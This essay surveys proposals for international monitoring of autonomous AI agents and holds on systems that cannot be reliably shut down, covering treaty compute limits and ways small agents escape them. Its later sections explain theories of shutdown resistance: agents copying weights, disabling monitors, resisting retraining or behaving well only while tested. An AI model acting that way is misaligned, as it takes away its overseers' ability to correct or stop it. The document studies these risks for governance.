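# International agreements to monitor autonomous AI and delay systems that cannot be reliably shut down

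## What the agreements would monitor, and why

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements on autonomous AI, meaning software that carries out long tasks on real computers with little human input. Member states would declare their most autonomous systems, let others check those declarations, and hold back any system that nobody could reliably switch off. The idea comes largely from arms control, where rivals have accepted limits on their weapons when each could see that the other was keeping to them. Whether it carries over to AI depends a good deal on what there is to monitor. Unlike a missile in a silo, an AI model is a set of files that a company can copy, alter and run in many places at once.

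### AI agents and how much they do alone

Such a system is usually called an AI agent. An agent can order the ingredients for a recipe that a chatbot built on the same model could only suggest. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, so *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 prominent agents by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, takes four properties from earlier work and gives a practical test for most of them.

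The first is autonomy, which means the system makes consequential decisions without continuous user input. The second is goal complexity, the ability to break a broad aim such as "make money" into smaller steps. The system met this criterion if it could reliably make at least three tool calls (requests to outside software, such as a web search) without step-by-step instructions. The third is interaction with an environment, which in practice meant that the agent could choose its tools and change things on a computer. The fourth is generality, the ability to handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

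An agreement that covered every agent above these low bars would include many harmless office tools, so its drafters would need some way to grade agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades them by what is left for the user to do, with five user roles in order of increasing agent autonomy. An operator plans and does the work, and the agent helps when asked. A collaborator splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives opinions and can pause the work, but the agent does the planning and may not let the user take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs permission for a step, such as logging in. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

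At the observer level, then, human control depends entirely on whether the off switch works. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak agent whose only tool is a calculator run unattended all day. A regulator therefore cannot infer an agent's autonomy from its test scores, and the regulator's findings may no longer hold once the developer changes a setting.

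Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes that regulators instead count actions. If experience shows that unsupervised sequences of up to T−1 actions carry very low risk, the regulator allows sequences of T. This is attractive because an agent's actions are easy to record, while their effects on the world often are not. The method is weakest where it infers the safety of longer sequences from shorter ones, because small additions to risk accumulate. A long clean record is also little evidence of future safety if a system behaves well only until a certain date, a possibility Osogami raises.

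### Where a monitor could look

Before the public can use an agent, a developer trains its underlying model by running huge quantities of data through specialised chips. This sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what it produces. Inference means running the finished model. Deployment means putting it to use, either for the public or inside the developer's organisation.

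Training is the easiest stage to notice, because the largest models need thousands of chips for months. Regulators measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Osogami cites a rule of thumb that estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments, this gives roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

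Agents owe much of their ability to inference, because the same model can search through more plans before it acts if it has more computing time. Some future agents may also keep learning as they work. Monitoring only the initial training would miss both. But inference is harder to monitor, since the monitor has to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely.

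Internal deployment is the stage that outsiders see least. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. An internal system generates none of the user complaints, outside research or press coverage that a public product does. It also often runs with fewer safeguards and wider access, including the ability to change company code or start new training runs. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies govern internal use, developers will use the most advanced future systems internally before releasing them. If so, an agreement that took effect only at public release would start too late to cover their first use.

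Existing and proposed laws differ on whether using a system inside the company that developed it counts as deployment. A United States federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, counts a system as deployed only when it leaves the developer's custody. California and New York require large developers to assess models they use "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. The EU's Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper read as including internal deployment. They also point out that internal deployment may have no definite start, because staff try a model, find it useful, give it more permissions, and some months later depend on it.

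A monitor could therefore check a system during training, before internal use, while it runs, and before public release. All four checks are less effective for small-scale activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies methods for monitoring activities that use thousands of advanced chips over several months. With most of those methods, it would be hard to detect a dangerous agent running on a few machines.

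### What makes a system hard to shut down

The fear behind the proposals is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Other definitions are much looser. The federal bill, for example, includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. Read literally, that might cover a coding agent that edits the wrong file.

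In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) rated 12 published scenarios by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to interrupt, and distinguished three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

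A hard-to-shut-down system is one that the people responsible for it cannot reliably stop without unacceptable harm or expense. Unlike loss of control, which is an event, this is a property that a system can have while behaving perfectly well. Testers can therefore look for it before anything has gone wrong, which matters for an agreement meant to allow early action. The property has three separate sources.

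One way shutdown can fail is that the system resists it. Shutdown resistance is any behaviour by an AI system that prevents or delays its being turned off, such as disabling a monitoring program or copying its own weights to another server. The term does not imply that the system has feelings or a wish to live. How likely such behaviour is to end in disaster is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but concluded that this was reason enough to keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible.

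A system can also be hard to stop because it is spread over many machines or owners, even if it never resists shutdown. The clearest example is an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. The developer can stop offering the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is no reliable way to keep people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

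AI agents that run on blockchains could also be hard to shut down. A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers maintain together, and some can run programs, called smart contracts, that even their creators cannot withdraw. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents on this kind of infrastructure that hold their own cryptographic keys in sealed hardware, so that not even the person who launched them can take over. To show how hard it can be to halt such a program, the paper cites The DAO, a smart contract that went wrong in 2016. Stopping it required a disputed change to the rules of the entire network. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining the two technologies, but they treat it as an open question which of these threats are realistic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus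 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that loss of control could also follow from a deliberate decision to release a highly agentic system.

The third source is dependence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) counts a loss of control as "accidental" when people have relied on AI systems for so long that they have lost the skills to manage without them, or cannot collectively agree to turn them off. The off switch still works in these cases, but people are afraid to use it. The *International AI Safety Report* calls a similar problem "passive" loss of control and concentrates on the active kind. It would be a mistake for a monitoring agreement to do the same, because a hospital network that cannot run without its scheduling agent has a shutdown problem even if the agent obeys every instruction.

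Each obstacle to shutdown needs its own test. Testers can switch an agent off in a laboratory to see whether it resists, but this does not show how many copies exist elsewhere or whether its users could cope without it.

### From declaration to release

Baker and colleagues assume a simple order of events: parties declare what they are doing, someone verifies the declarations, and enforcement may follow. One of their sample rules would halt the further development or large-scale deployment of a model while it posed unmanageable security risks. Feng and colleagues add a procedure for individual agents. A developer submits the agent to an outside body, along with evidence that it acts with no more than a stated level of autonomy. The body runs its own tests, then issues a certificate or sends the agent back. Putting the two together gives a chain of five steps:

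1. Declaration: the developer reports the system to its government, which reports it to the other parties.
2. Monitoring: inspectors or instruments collect information about the system and the computers it runs on.
3. Evaluation: testers examine whether people could stop it.
4. A hold on deployment: the developer may not put the system to use until the testers' concerns are met.
5. Release or refusal.

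A hypothetical agent named Quay runs container ports. It assigns cranes, books lorries and pays suppliers, and asks a human only about large payments. Its developer declares that it trained the model on 20,000 chips over four months, and also declares the data centre, the agent's tools and its level of autonomy (the user is an approver). Inspectors find that the declaration is consistent with the data centre's power use. They also learn that the developer's engineers have been using Quay for two months to manage the company's servers. This would matter only if the agreement covered internal deployment and not just public release, in which case the hold should already have applied.

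The testers then interrupt Quay in the middle of hundreds of jobs, and it stops every time, so it passes on resistance. It fails on the other two counts. The developer plans to let every port install its own copy, and nobody could be sure of recalling them all. Two of the ports also admit that they could work by hand for only about a day.

During the hold, the developer agrees to keep the weights in its own data centres and serve the ports over the network. The ports agree to keep enough trained staff to work without Quay and to rehearse doing so. The testers check both promises and approve the release. Quay would need another evaluation if it gained a new tool or moved to the observer level. If the developer had refused the conditions, the testers would have refused the release. The hold has to come before the ports receive their copies, because a later refusal would not recover them.

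In this story, the developer's account of Quay is reporting, the collection of power data is monitoring, and the comparison of the two is verification. Scher and Thiergart describe verification mechanisms as ways for one party to become more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Reporting can happen without verification. For example, California's developers send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no independent means of checking them. An activity can also be monitored without being banned. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) distinguishes "controlled" research, which inspectors would watch, from "banned" research.

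Verification can establish that a developer followed a technical rule, such as passing a particular test, but not whether the rule captures the danger. Better instruments would not remove this limit. Baker and colleagues leave open the question of whether the rule captures the danger.

### Why an agreement and not only national law

A single country could write all five steps into its own law. Scher and Thiergart concede that this might be enough for a while if the United States kept its lead in AI, controlled exports of advanced chips and guarded its model weights well, because it could then govern the most advanced systems alone. But this would work only until another country could build or steal a comparable system.

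If a country without such a lead holds back every agent it cannot reliably stop and its rival does not, it weakens its own industry and may still suffer the damage if the rival's system gets loose, as Baker and colleagues observe. Scher and Thiergart add that the developer's country keeps most of the benefit of a more powerful system while the whole world shares the risk, so each state may have reason to press ahead even if all would prefer to slow down together. An agreement changes these incentives only if the parties can check on each other. That is one reason the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and impose the strictest limits later.

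States also have reasons to be wary of monitoring. Inspectors who can see how a rival's model works might steal it, and a body that can approve or refuse AI systems could abuse that power. But national rules face pressure from abroad with or without a treaty. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be retreating from stricter proposals, each for fear of falling behind the other.

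## What the written proposals would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is written as a full treaty, with definitions, governing bodies, inspections and a withdrawal clause. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. MIRI, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, expects a catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The team was mainly concerned with artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, rather than with the agents that companies sell today. The agreement would ban anyone from building superintelligence until researchers knew how to make it safe, possibly for decades.

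Other researchers have written rules for agents themselves. Their proposals are much shorter than the MIRI draft, and most don't specify who would inspect whom. But they cover agents built from existing models, which that draft mostly misses.

### Limits on training

The drafters would have preferred to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They settled for the amount of computing that goes into training, measured in FLOP, as a stand-in. The draft sets three thresholds:

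- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, nobody may carry out post-training, which is further training of a finished model, for example to make it better at using tools.
- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer needs approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor the training.

Smaller training runs would need no permission. The limits are strict even by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model close to the best models of that summer, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the treaty would allow. The team chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better methods keep making models of the same size more capable. Projects such as medical software and self-driving cars could receive exemptions.

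The separate limit on post-training deals with models that people already have. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from running those copies, but it could forbid large changes to them. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement would therefore count as post-training.

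Suppose a developer wants to train a new model with 10²³ FLOP. Before the run starts, the developer's government reports it to the Coalition Technical Body, an international agency that the treaty would create. The report covers all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors for the United States and China, on site at the data centre, then have to approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or ask for changes. The inspectors also check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. During training, the agency can ask for copies of the unfinished model. If it finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe.

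This pause is the closest thing in the draft to a hold on deployment, but it applies while the model is still in training. MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles mentions no separate approval for deploying a finished model. The agency may test new models, but it does so to find out whether the thresholds need to change.

An Executive Council oversees the agency. Its only members at first are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the agency's decisions. In an emergency, the agency's Director-General can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

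The consensus rule weakens challenge inspections, which a party demands at short notice because it suspects another of cheating. The MIRI draft requires a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such inspections a year, but the council must agree to each one. As long as the United States and China are the council's only members, each could block inspections on its own territory. A secret project would matter most in these two countries, but challenge inspections would work mainly against others. Both countries would still have their intelligence services, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers.

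A party under suspicion would have five days to answer an inquiry. The council could respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or by calling for sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty would permit narrow cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to make sure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

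The drafters also restrict research, because it could weaken any rule based on the amount of computing used. They cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ at the start, and the developer would not have to report the run. The parties would therefore stop work on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading training over many small sites.

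### The sixteen-chip limit

The treaty also limits how much hardware can go undeclared, because developers could otherwise evade the FLOP limits by training in secret. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Any connected group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters, including the location, type and number of the chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

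Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a small company could own them without any inspector knowing. How much it could train on them is a matter of simple arithmetic. At full speed the chips perform 16 × 990 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, operations a second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and the draft assumes that they reach half their peak speed, which gives about 7.9 × 10¹⁵. Dividing each threshold by this rate gives the time needed to reach it:

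| Threshold | Time on 16 H100s at 16-bit precision | Time at 8-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 15 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 5 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) | 4 years | 2 years |

The MIRI draft gives the shorter times for the top and bottom rows because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips do twice as fast. Its definition of FLOP counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer using 8-bit arithmetic would reach each limit in half the time.

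The limit makes sense for training a new model. Someone with 16 hidden chips could pass the monitoring threshold in a couple of weeks, but reaching the ban would take two to four years, and few people would wait that long for a model that would probably be out of date by then. The limit works less well against post-training, because a company could break that ban in a few months on hardware that no inspector visits.

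It could also do a lot without breaking any rule. At six operations per parameter per word fragment, 10²² FLOP is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion fragments, which is more text than 100,000 ordinary books contain. Whether this training would make the model a good agent depends on the text's content, but a lack of computing power would probably not be the obstacle.

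The team considered a lower limit, such as eight H100-equivalents, but small clusters are hard to find. Its commentary describes sites with 10,000 chips as probably easy to locate, sites with 1,000 as uncertain, and sites with fewer than 100 as potentially quite difficult. Governments might therefore struggle to enforce even the limit of 16.

### Agents that already exist

The treaty defines a training run as a process that changes a model's parameters. Much of the work of building an agent does not change the parameters. A programmer can write better instructions, connect the model to a company's payment system, give it a memory, or let it compare many plans before it acts. None of this counts as training, so a company could make an existing model far more autonomous without reporting anything.

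The research restrictions might cover some agent-building. According to the commentary, they should extend to better algorithms for inference, but the examples in the article concern training methods and chips. A court or council that read the article narrowly would exclude most agent-building from the restrictions.

Inspectors would also monitor how declared data centres use their chips, but their job is to confirm that the chips are running old models and not training new ones. One suggested method is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training needs much faster connections than inference does. This would not show inspectors what the old models were doing, and the proposals would permit inference both for a chatbot that helps with homework and for an agent that manages a port.

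MIRI's team knew about this gap. It wrote that if a model already existed that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures. The team left those measures out because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to need them. It also warned that monitoring would get harder, or even impossible, the longer AI improved before an agreement took effect. More than a year has passed, and any treaty signed now would have to deal with much more capable models.

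The draft would make some existing agents easier to stop by gathering most AI chips into known facilities, where governments could turn them off. It also allows for devices that let the council disable chips remotely if it cannot verify how they are being used. An agent that needed thousands of chips could run only in those facilities, but a copy small enough to run on 16 chips would be as hard to stop as it is now. Military and intelligence data centres are another weak point, because foreign inspectors might get less physical access to them.

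MIRI does not expect governments to accept all of this at once, so it describes a path that would start with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each country would also begin tracking its own chips and research. In the next stage, officials would set up secure channels, notify each other before major training runs, and periodically disclose the abilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems. They would then test inspection methods together and negotiate binding limits. For agents, the second stage might be more useful than the final treaty, because the disclosures would cover finished systems. But the disclosures would be voluntary and would not require anyone to hold a system back.

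### Rules for agents themselves

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and four colleagues proposed a ban on what they called long-term planning agents. The algorithm of such an agent makes plans and prefers whichever one it expects to serve its goal best over a long period. In an interview that year with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that not all such agents would be harmful, but that nobody yet knows how to build one that could escape human control and would choose not to. Testing does not solve the problem, because an agent clever enough to escape might also be clever enough to notice the test and behave well until it is released.

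Cohen would have regulators act before anyone builds a long-term planning agent that could take over human infrastructure. They would list the abilities a takeover would need, estimate what resources and training would produce them, and forbid anyone to develop a long-term planning agent using that level of resources and training. Treaties would extend the ban to other countries and include steps to verify compliance. The ban would end when someone could show that such an agent was safe. Cohen mentioned further enforcement measures in the interview but did not describe them. He suggested that more openness about big companies' safety tests would help in the meantime.

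It is hard to decide which systems a ban should cover. Cohen suggested FLOP as a crude measure, but was unsure whether the safe limit was 10 to the power of twenty-something or thirty-something, a difference of a factor of billions. He accepted that a ban would stop some harmless systems, and did not think anyone could draw a very precise boundary soon. Osogami points out that training compute is the only specific criterion Cohen and his colleagues offer, so in practice their rule about abilities would be another limit on compute.

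Osogami proposes limiting the number of actions an agent can take without supervision and raising that limit as evidence of safety builds up, in the simplest version by one action at a time. To get permission, a developer or deployer would give a regulatory authority a description of what the agent is allowed to do, the maximum number of actions before a human has to step in, and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. The authority would then decide whether the agent could go into use. Each type of agent would have its own limit, so a program that controls machinery might have a lower one than a program that writes reports.

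Osogami also considered and rejected counting the computing that an agent uses while it runs. It is often unclear where one run ends, since an agent can save its results and another can continue from them later. Several organisations may run copies of the same agent without knowing about each other, which raises the chance that one copy will find a dangerous loophole. An agent that keeps learning can also come to need much less computing for the same task.

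One problem with counting actions is that the developer decides what an action is. "Book a lorry" and "book all of next month's transport" could each count as one action, so a developer who defined actions broadly could make a long job look short. Osogami expects regulators to refuse agents whose list of permitted actions is too open-ended to check. He extends the count to groups of agents that work together, but has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

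Taken literally, the simplest version would also be very slow. If each additional action needed a week of evidence, moving from 50 unsupervised actions to 1,000 would take 950 weeks, or about 18 years. To go faster, a regulator would have to allow larger jumps, with weaker evidence for each. Osogami writes that slowing the growth of autonomy is the intention, but he is less clear about who would stop an agent at its limit. One idea is for the agent to count its own actions and shut itself down, but this assumes the agent will obey, which is what the rule is meant to guarantee. He lists reliable halting among the open questions.

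*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes examining the model's internals and divides agency into three measurable parts. Preference rigidity is how firmly a system keeps to its preferred methods. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without human input. Goal persistence is how strongly it continues to pursue a goal when it meets obstacles.

To measure these parts of agency, developers would train probes, small statistical models that read a property from the numbers inside a larger model as it runs. In 2024 another team used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and economic status. Boddy and Joseph think the same technique could work for agency. The operator would set a target between −1 and 1 for each part, and software would adjust the model's internal numbers until the probe's reading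 matched it. They have not tested this, and say it needs validation across different kinds of agents.

If the measurements worked, regulators could require tests before deployment to see whether an agent stays controllable and within its permitted level when testers deliberately provoke it. They could also set lower limits for sensitive industries, and insurers could charge more for riskier agents. Developers would have to stop further development or deployment of any agent that exceeded an absolute ceiling. Unlike a count of actions, these measurements would be hard to fake through good behaviour. But testers would need access to the inside of the model, which companies and governments most want to protect from foreign inspectors.

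In one example, Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure could have little independence but high goal persistence, for the sake of reliability. But persistence may be more worrying than independence when an agent has to be shut down, because an agent that is very good at working around obstacles might also work around an operator trying to stop it.

### Red lines and reports of danger

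The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the proposal that deals most directly with shutdown. Its organisers launched it at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviours and uses to prohibit. Computerworld's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* lists possible bans, including bans on AI that copies itself without permission and on AI that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control over it.

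The call leaves the reporting rules to later negotiations. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* describes the call's hoped-for result as a UN resolution or, preferably, a joint statement by ministers that would open talks on a binding treaty. The treaty would need clear prohibitions, verification that outsiders could audit, and an independent body to oversee it.

Negotiators would have to decide what "immediately" means. A power grid operator may need several minutes to disconnect an agent safely, but an agent that was copying itself could do a lot of damage in that time. Negotiators would also have to decide whether the red line applied to open-weight models, whose copies nobody can recall. A strict reading would forbid the release of any seriously dangerous open-weight agent, while a reading that only required each user to be able to stop their own copy would permit nearly all of them.

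Some of the same campaigners have since turned to how AI systems are developed. Their *Statement on RSI 2026*, which AI Safety Connect published with two other organisations in September 2026, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Such a limit would apply inside AI companies, before there was a new agent to inspect.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that a developer should quickly tell its home government if AI-accelerated research produces new abilities that create or increase a potentially catastrophic risk. The developer should also protect its critical software from theft by outsiders, employees and AI systems. The reporting rule would cover internal systems that a rule about public release would miss. However, it relies on the developer to recognise the danger, and other countries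 would learn about it only if the home government told them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on common capability limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, a Newsweek opinion piece, Fauchet (2026) welcomed the idea but argued that voluntary limits give an advantage to whoever ignores them. He also asked who would measure the limits and check compliance, and thought that any standard would need revision within a year or two. Pachocki's plan links monitoring to delay more directly than the other proposals do, because development would wait until monitoring was good enough. A company eager to proceed would have a reason to choose an easy milestone, so it would matter a great deal who set it.

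The last kind of trigger is an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses an incident that OpenAI disclosed to the public and to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The EU's AI Act allows EU regulators to share such information with their American counterparts, so this is already a small form of international reporting. LawAI warns against reading too much into it, because the legal duty to report has important limits.

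The table compares the main proposals by what sets them in motion.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who reports, to whom and when | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Computing used in training | Governments, to the Coalition Technical Body, before training starts | Approval or refusal, and possibly a pause |
| Cohen and colleagues | Capability, estimated from training resources | Regulators set the line in advance; treaties add verification | No development until someone can show that it is safe |
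| Osogami | Number of unsupervised actions | Developers or deployers, to a regulator, before deployment | Permission with a limit, or refusal |
| Boddy and Joseph | Measured agency | Developers show test results before release | Limits by industry, insurance costs and an absolute ceiling |
| Red lines call | Prohibited abilities, including resistance to termination | Left to negotiation | Prohibition |
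| *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* | New catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research | Developers, to their home government, soon after the risk appears | The government decides |
| EU incident reporting | Incident | Developers, to the AI Office, after the event | Investigation, and possibly sharing with the United States |

### One agent under each rule

A small company wants to compete with Quay, the port agent from the earlier example. It downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which its original developer trained on 15 trillion word fragments before any treaty existed. That training took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The company trains the model further for a week on 16 H100s, using about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. It then adds software that makes plans, books lorries and pays suppliers, and sells the result to ports as Bollard. Each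 port runs its own copy on a few chips.

The MIRI draft would not restrict Bollard, and the company would have followed every rule in it. The original training happened before the treaty, the extra training is half the amount that would need approval, and the ports have too few chips to be inspected. If a large port ran its copy in a declared data centre, inspectors would find ordinary inference.

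A rule based on capability might catch Bollard, depending on how regulators estimate capability. The planning software favors plans that move more containers over the coming months, which fits Cohen's definition of a long-term planning agent fairly well. Bollard would look trivial if regulators counted only the company's own training, but the total would be more than a thousand times higher if they included the original model's training. Neither total accounts for the planning software, which may be what makes Bollard dangerous. Testers could examine Bollard's abilities directly, but they would have to test the finished agent with all its tools, since the original developer's tests of the bare model would not be enough.

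An incident rule applies to agents of any origin, but it takes effect only after Bollard has caused harm. That may be acceptable if the harm is a few wrong payments, since the authorities can warn the other ports and demand a correction. It is no use if the first serious incident cannot be reversed. Even in milder cases, the company cannot withdraw the copies by itself and depends on every port to cooperate.

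The red line on termination could stop Bollard before its release, but only if it covers all the copies together. Each copy would pass if judged separately, because each port can switch off its own machine, but the company cannot switch off all of them. A treaty would have to state whether the red line applies to each copy or to all of them together.

Autonomy rules fit Bollard best because they apply whenever someone wants to use an agent, however that person obtained it. Under Osogami's scheme, the company would have to list Bollard's permitted actions, propose a limit on how many it could take in a row, and provide evidence from shorter sequences. A regulator could, for example, require a person's approval after every 50 bookings until Bollard's record justified a higher limit. Anyone with the weights could also use Boddy and Joseph's probes to look inside the model, but they could remove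 the controls too, as a port manager might if the interruptions were annoying.

The regulator also has to know that Bollard exists. Satellites can see the huge data centres of frontier developers, but Bollard has only a rack of computers and a website. Osogami's scheme allows the duty to fall on deployers as well as developers, and in a case like this deployers should probably bear it. The deployers here are ports, which are large, licensed businesses that inspectors can visit, and a law could forbid them from running an agent without a certificate.

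## Theoretical arguments about why a shutdown might fail

A port that runs Bollard can always cut the power to its own machine. The proposals for red lines and autonomy limits are also meant to address a more capable agent that would stop people from doing so. The arguments for expecting such an agent come mostly from philosophy and decision theory, and researchers worked out many of them before today's agents existed. These arguments concern what an agent would do if it chose its actions well in pursuit of a goal.

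### Staying on as a means to other ends

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including self-protection, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. His example, in the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it would give a very low score to any action that leads to its being turned off, even if nobody programmed it to fear death. Omohundro expected such a robot to resist anyone who tried to unplug it, and to break into other machines to copy itself.

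Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Staying in operation is an obvious candidate, because an agent can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it is still running. The thesis doesn't cover every goal. For example, an agent that only has to finish a job by noon has no such reason to keep running afterward.

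Bostrom thought that preserving its final goals would be in a sense even more fundamental to an agent than survival. Software can copy itself exactly, so losing one copy may matter little if others with the same goals keep running. An agent that stops promptly when an inspector switches off one copy might therefore still resist retraining, or an attempt to switch off all the copies at once.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes one mathematical version of the argument, by Turner and colleagues, in which an agent's first move takes it into one of two rooms or into permanent shutdown. Only the rooms offer further choices. Suppose there are five possible final states, including shutdown, and the agent's only goal is to end up in a particular one of them. If each state is equally likely to be the goal, there is a four in five chance that the agent must avoid shutdown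 to achieve it.

But developers don't pick goals at random, and random goals may not produce every tendency on Bostrom's list. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that agents with randomly selected desires would tend to make choices that leave less to chance and to keep their present desires. An agent could also avoid shutdown without causing a disaster. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Turner's argument would support a prediction of catastrophe if agents saw completely disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown.

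### What a correctable agent would have to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, approached the problem from the designer's side. They call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they set four minimum conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
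3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

When the testers in the earlier example interrupted Quay in the middle of its jobs, they were checking only the first condition.

An obvious way to build an agent that shuts down on command is to reward it for shutting down when someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues showed how hard it is to choose the size of the reward. If the agent expects more from continuing to run, it has an incentive to keep people from pressing the button. If it expects more from shutting down, it has an incentive to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. The reward therefore has to match what the agent expects from continuing to run, even as its prospects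 change.

A technique called utility indifference makes this adjustment automatically. An agent built this way shuts down when someone presses the button, but it will not make even a small sacrifice to ensure that the systems it builds can also be stopped. If Quay wrote new software for a port's cranes, it would leave out the stop command whenever including it took a little longer.

The second fault is that the technique can give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. It makes the agent value each plan as if nobody will press the shutdown button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But if the agent builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 points and would build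 the device. In a less trivial setting, it might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they went badly.

Soares and colleagues also doubted that penalties for deception would work, since the agent would still have a reason to search for tricks the penalties did not cover. "Shut down" is also hard to define. If an agent is running heavy machinery on a building site, an instant halt could endanger people nearby.

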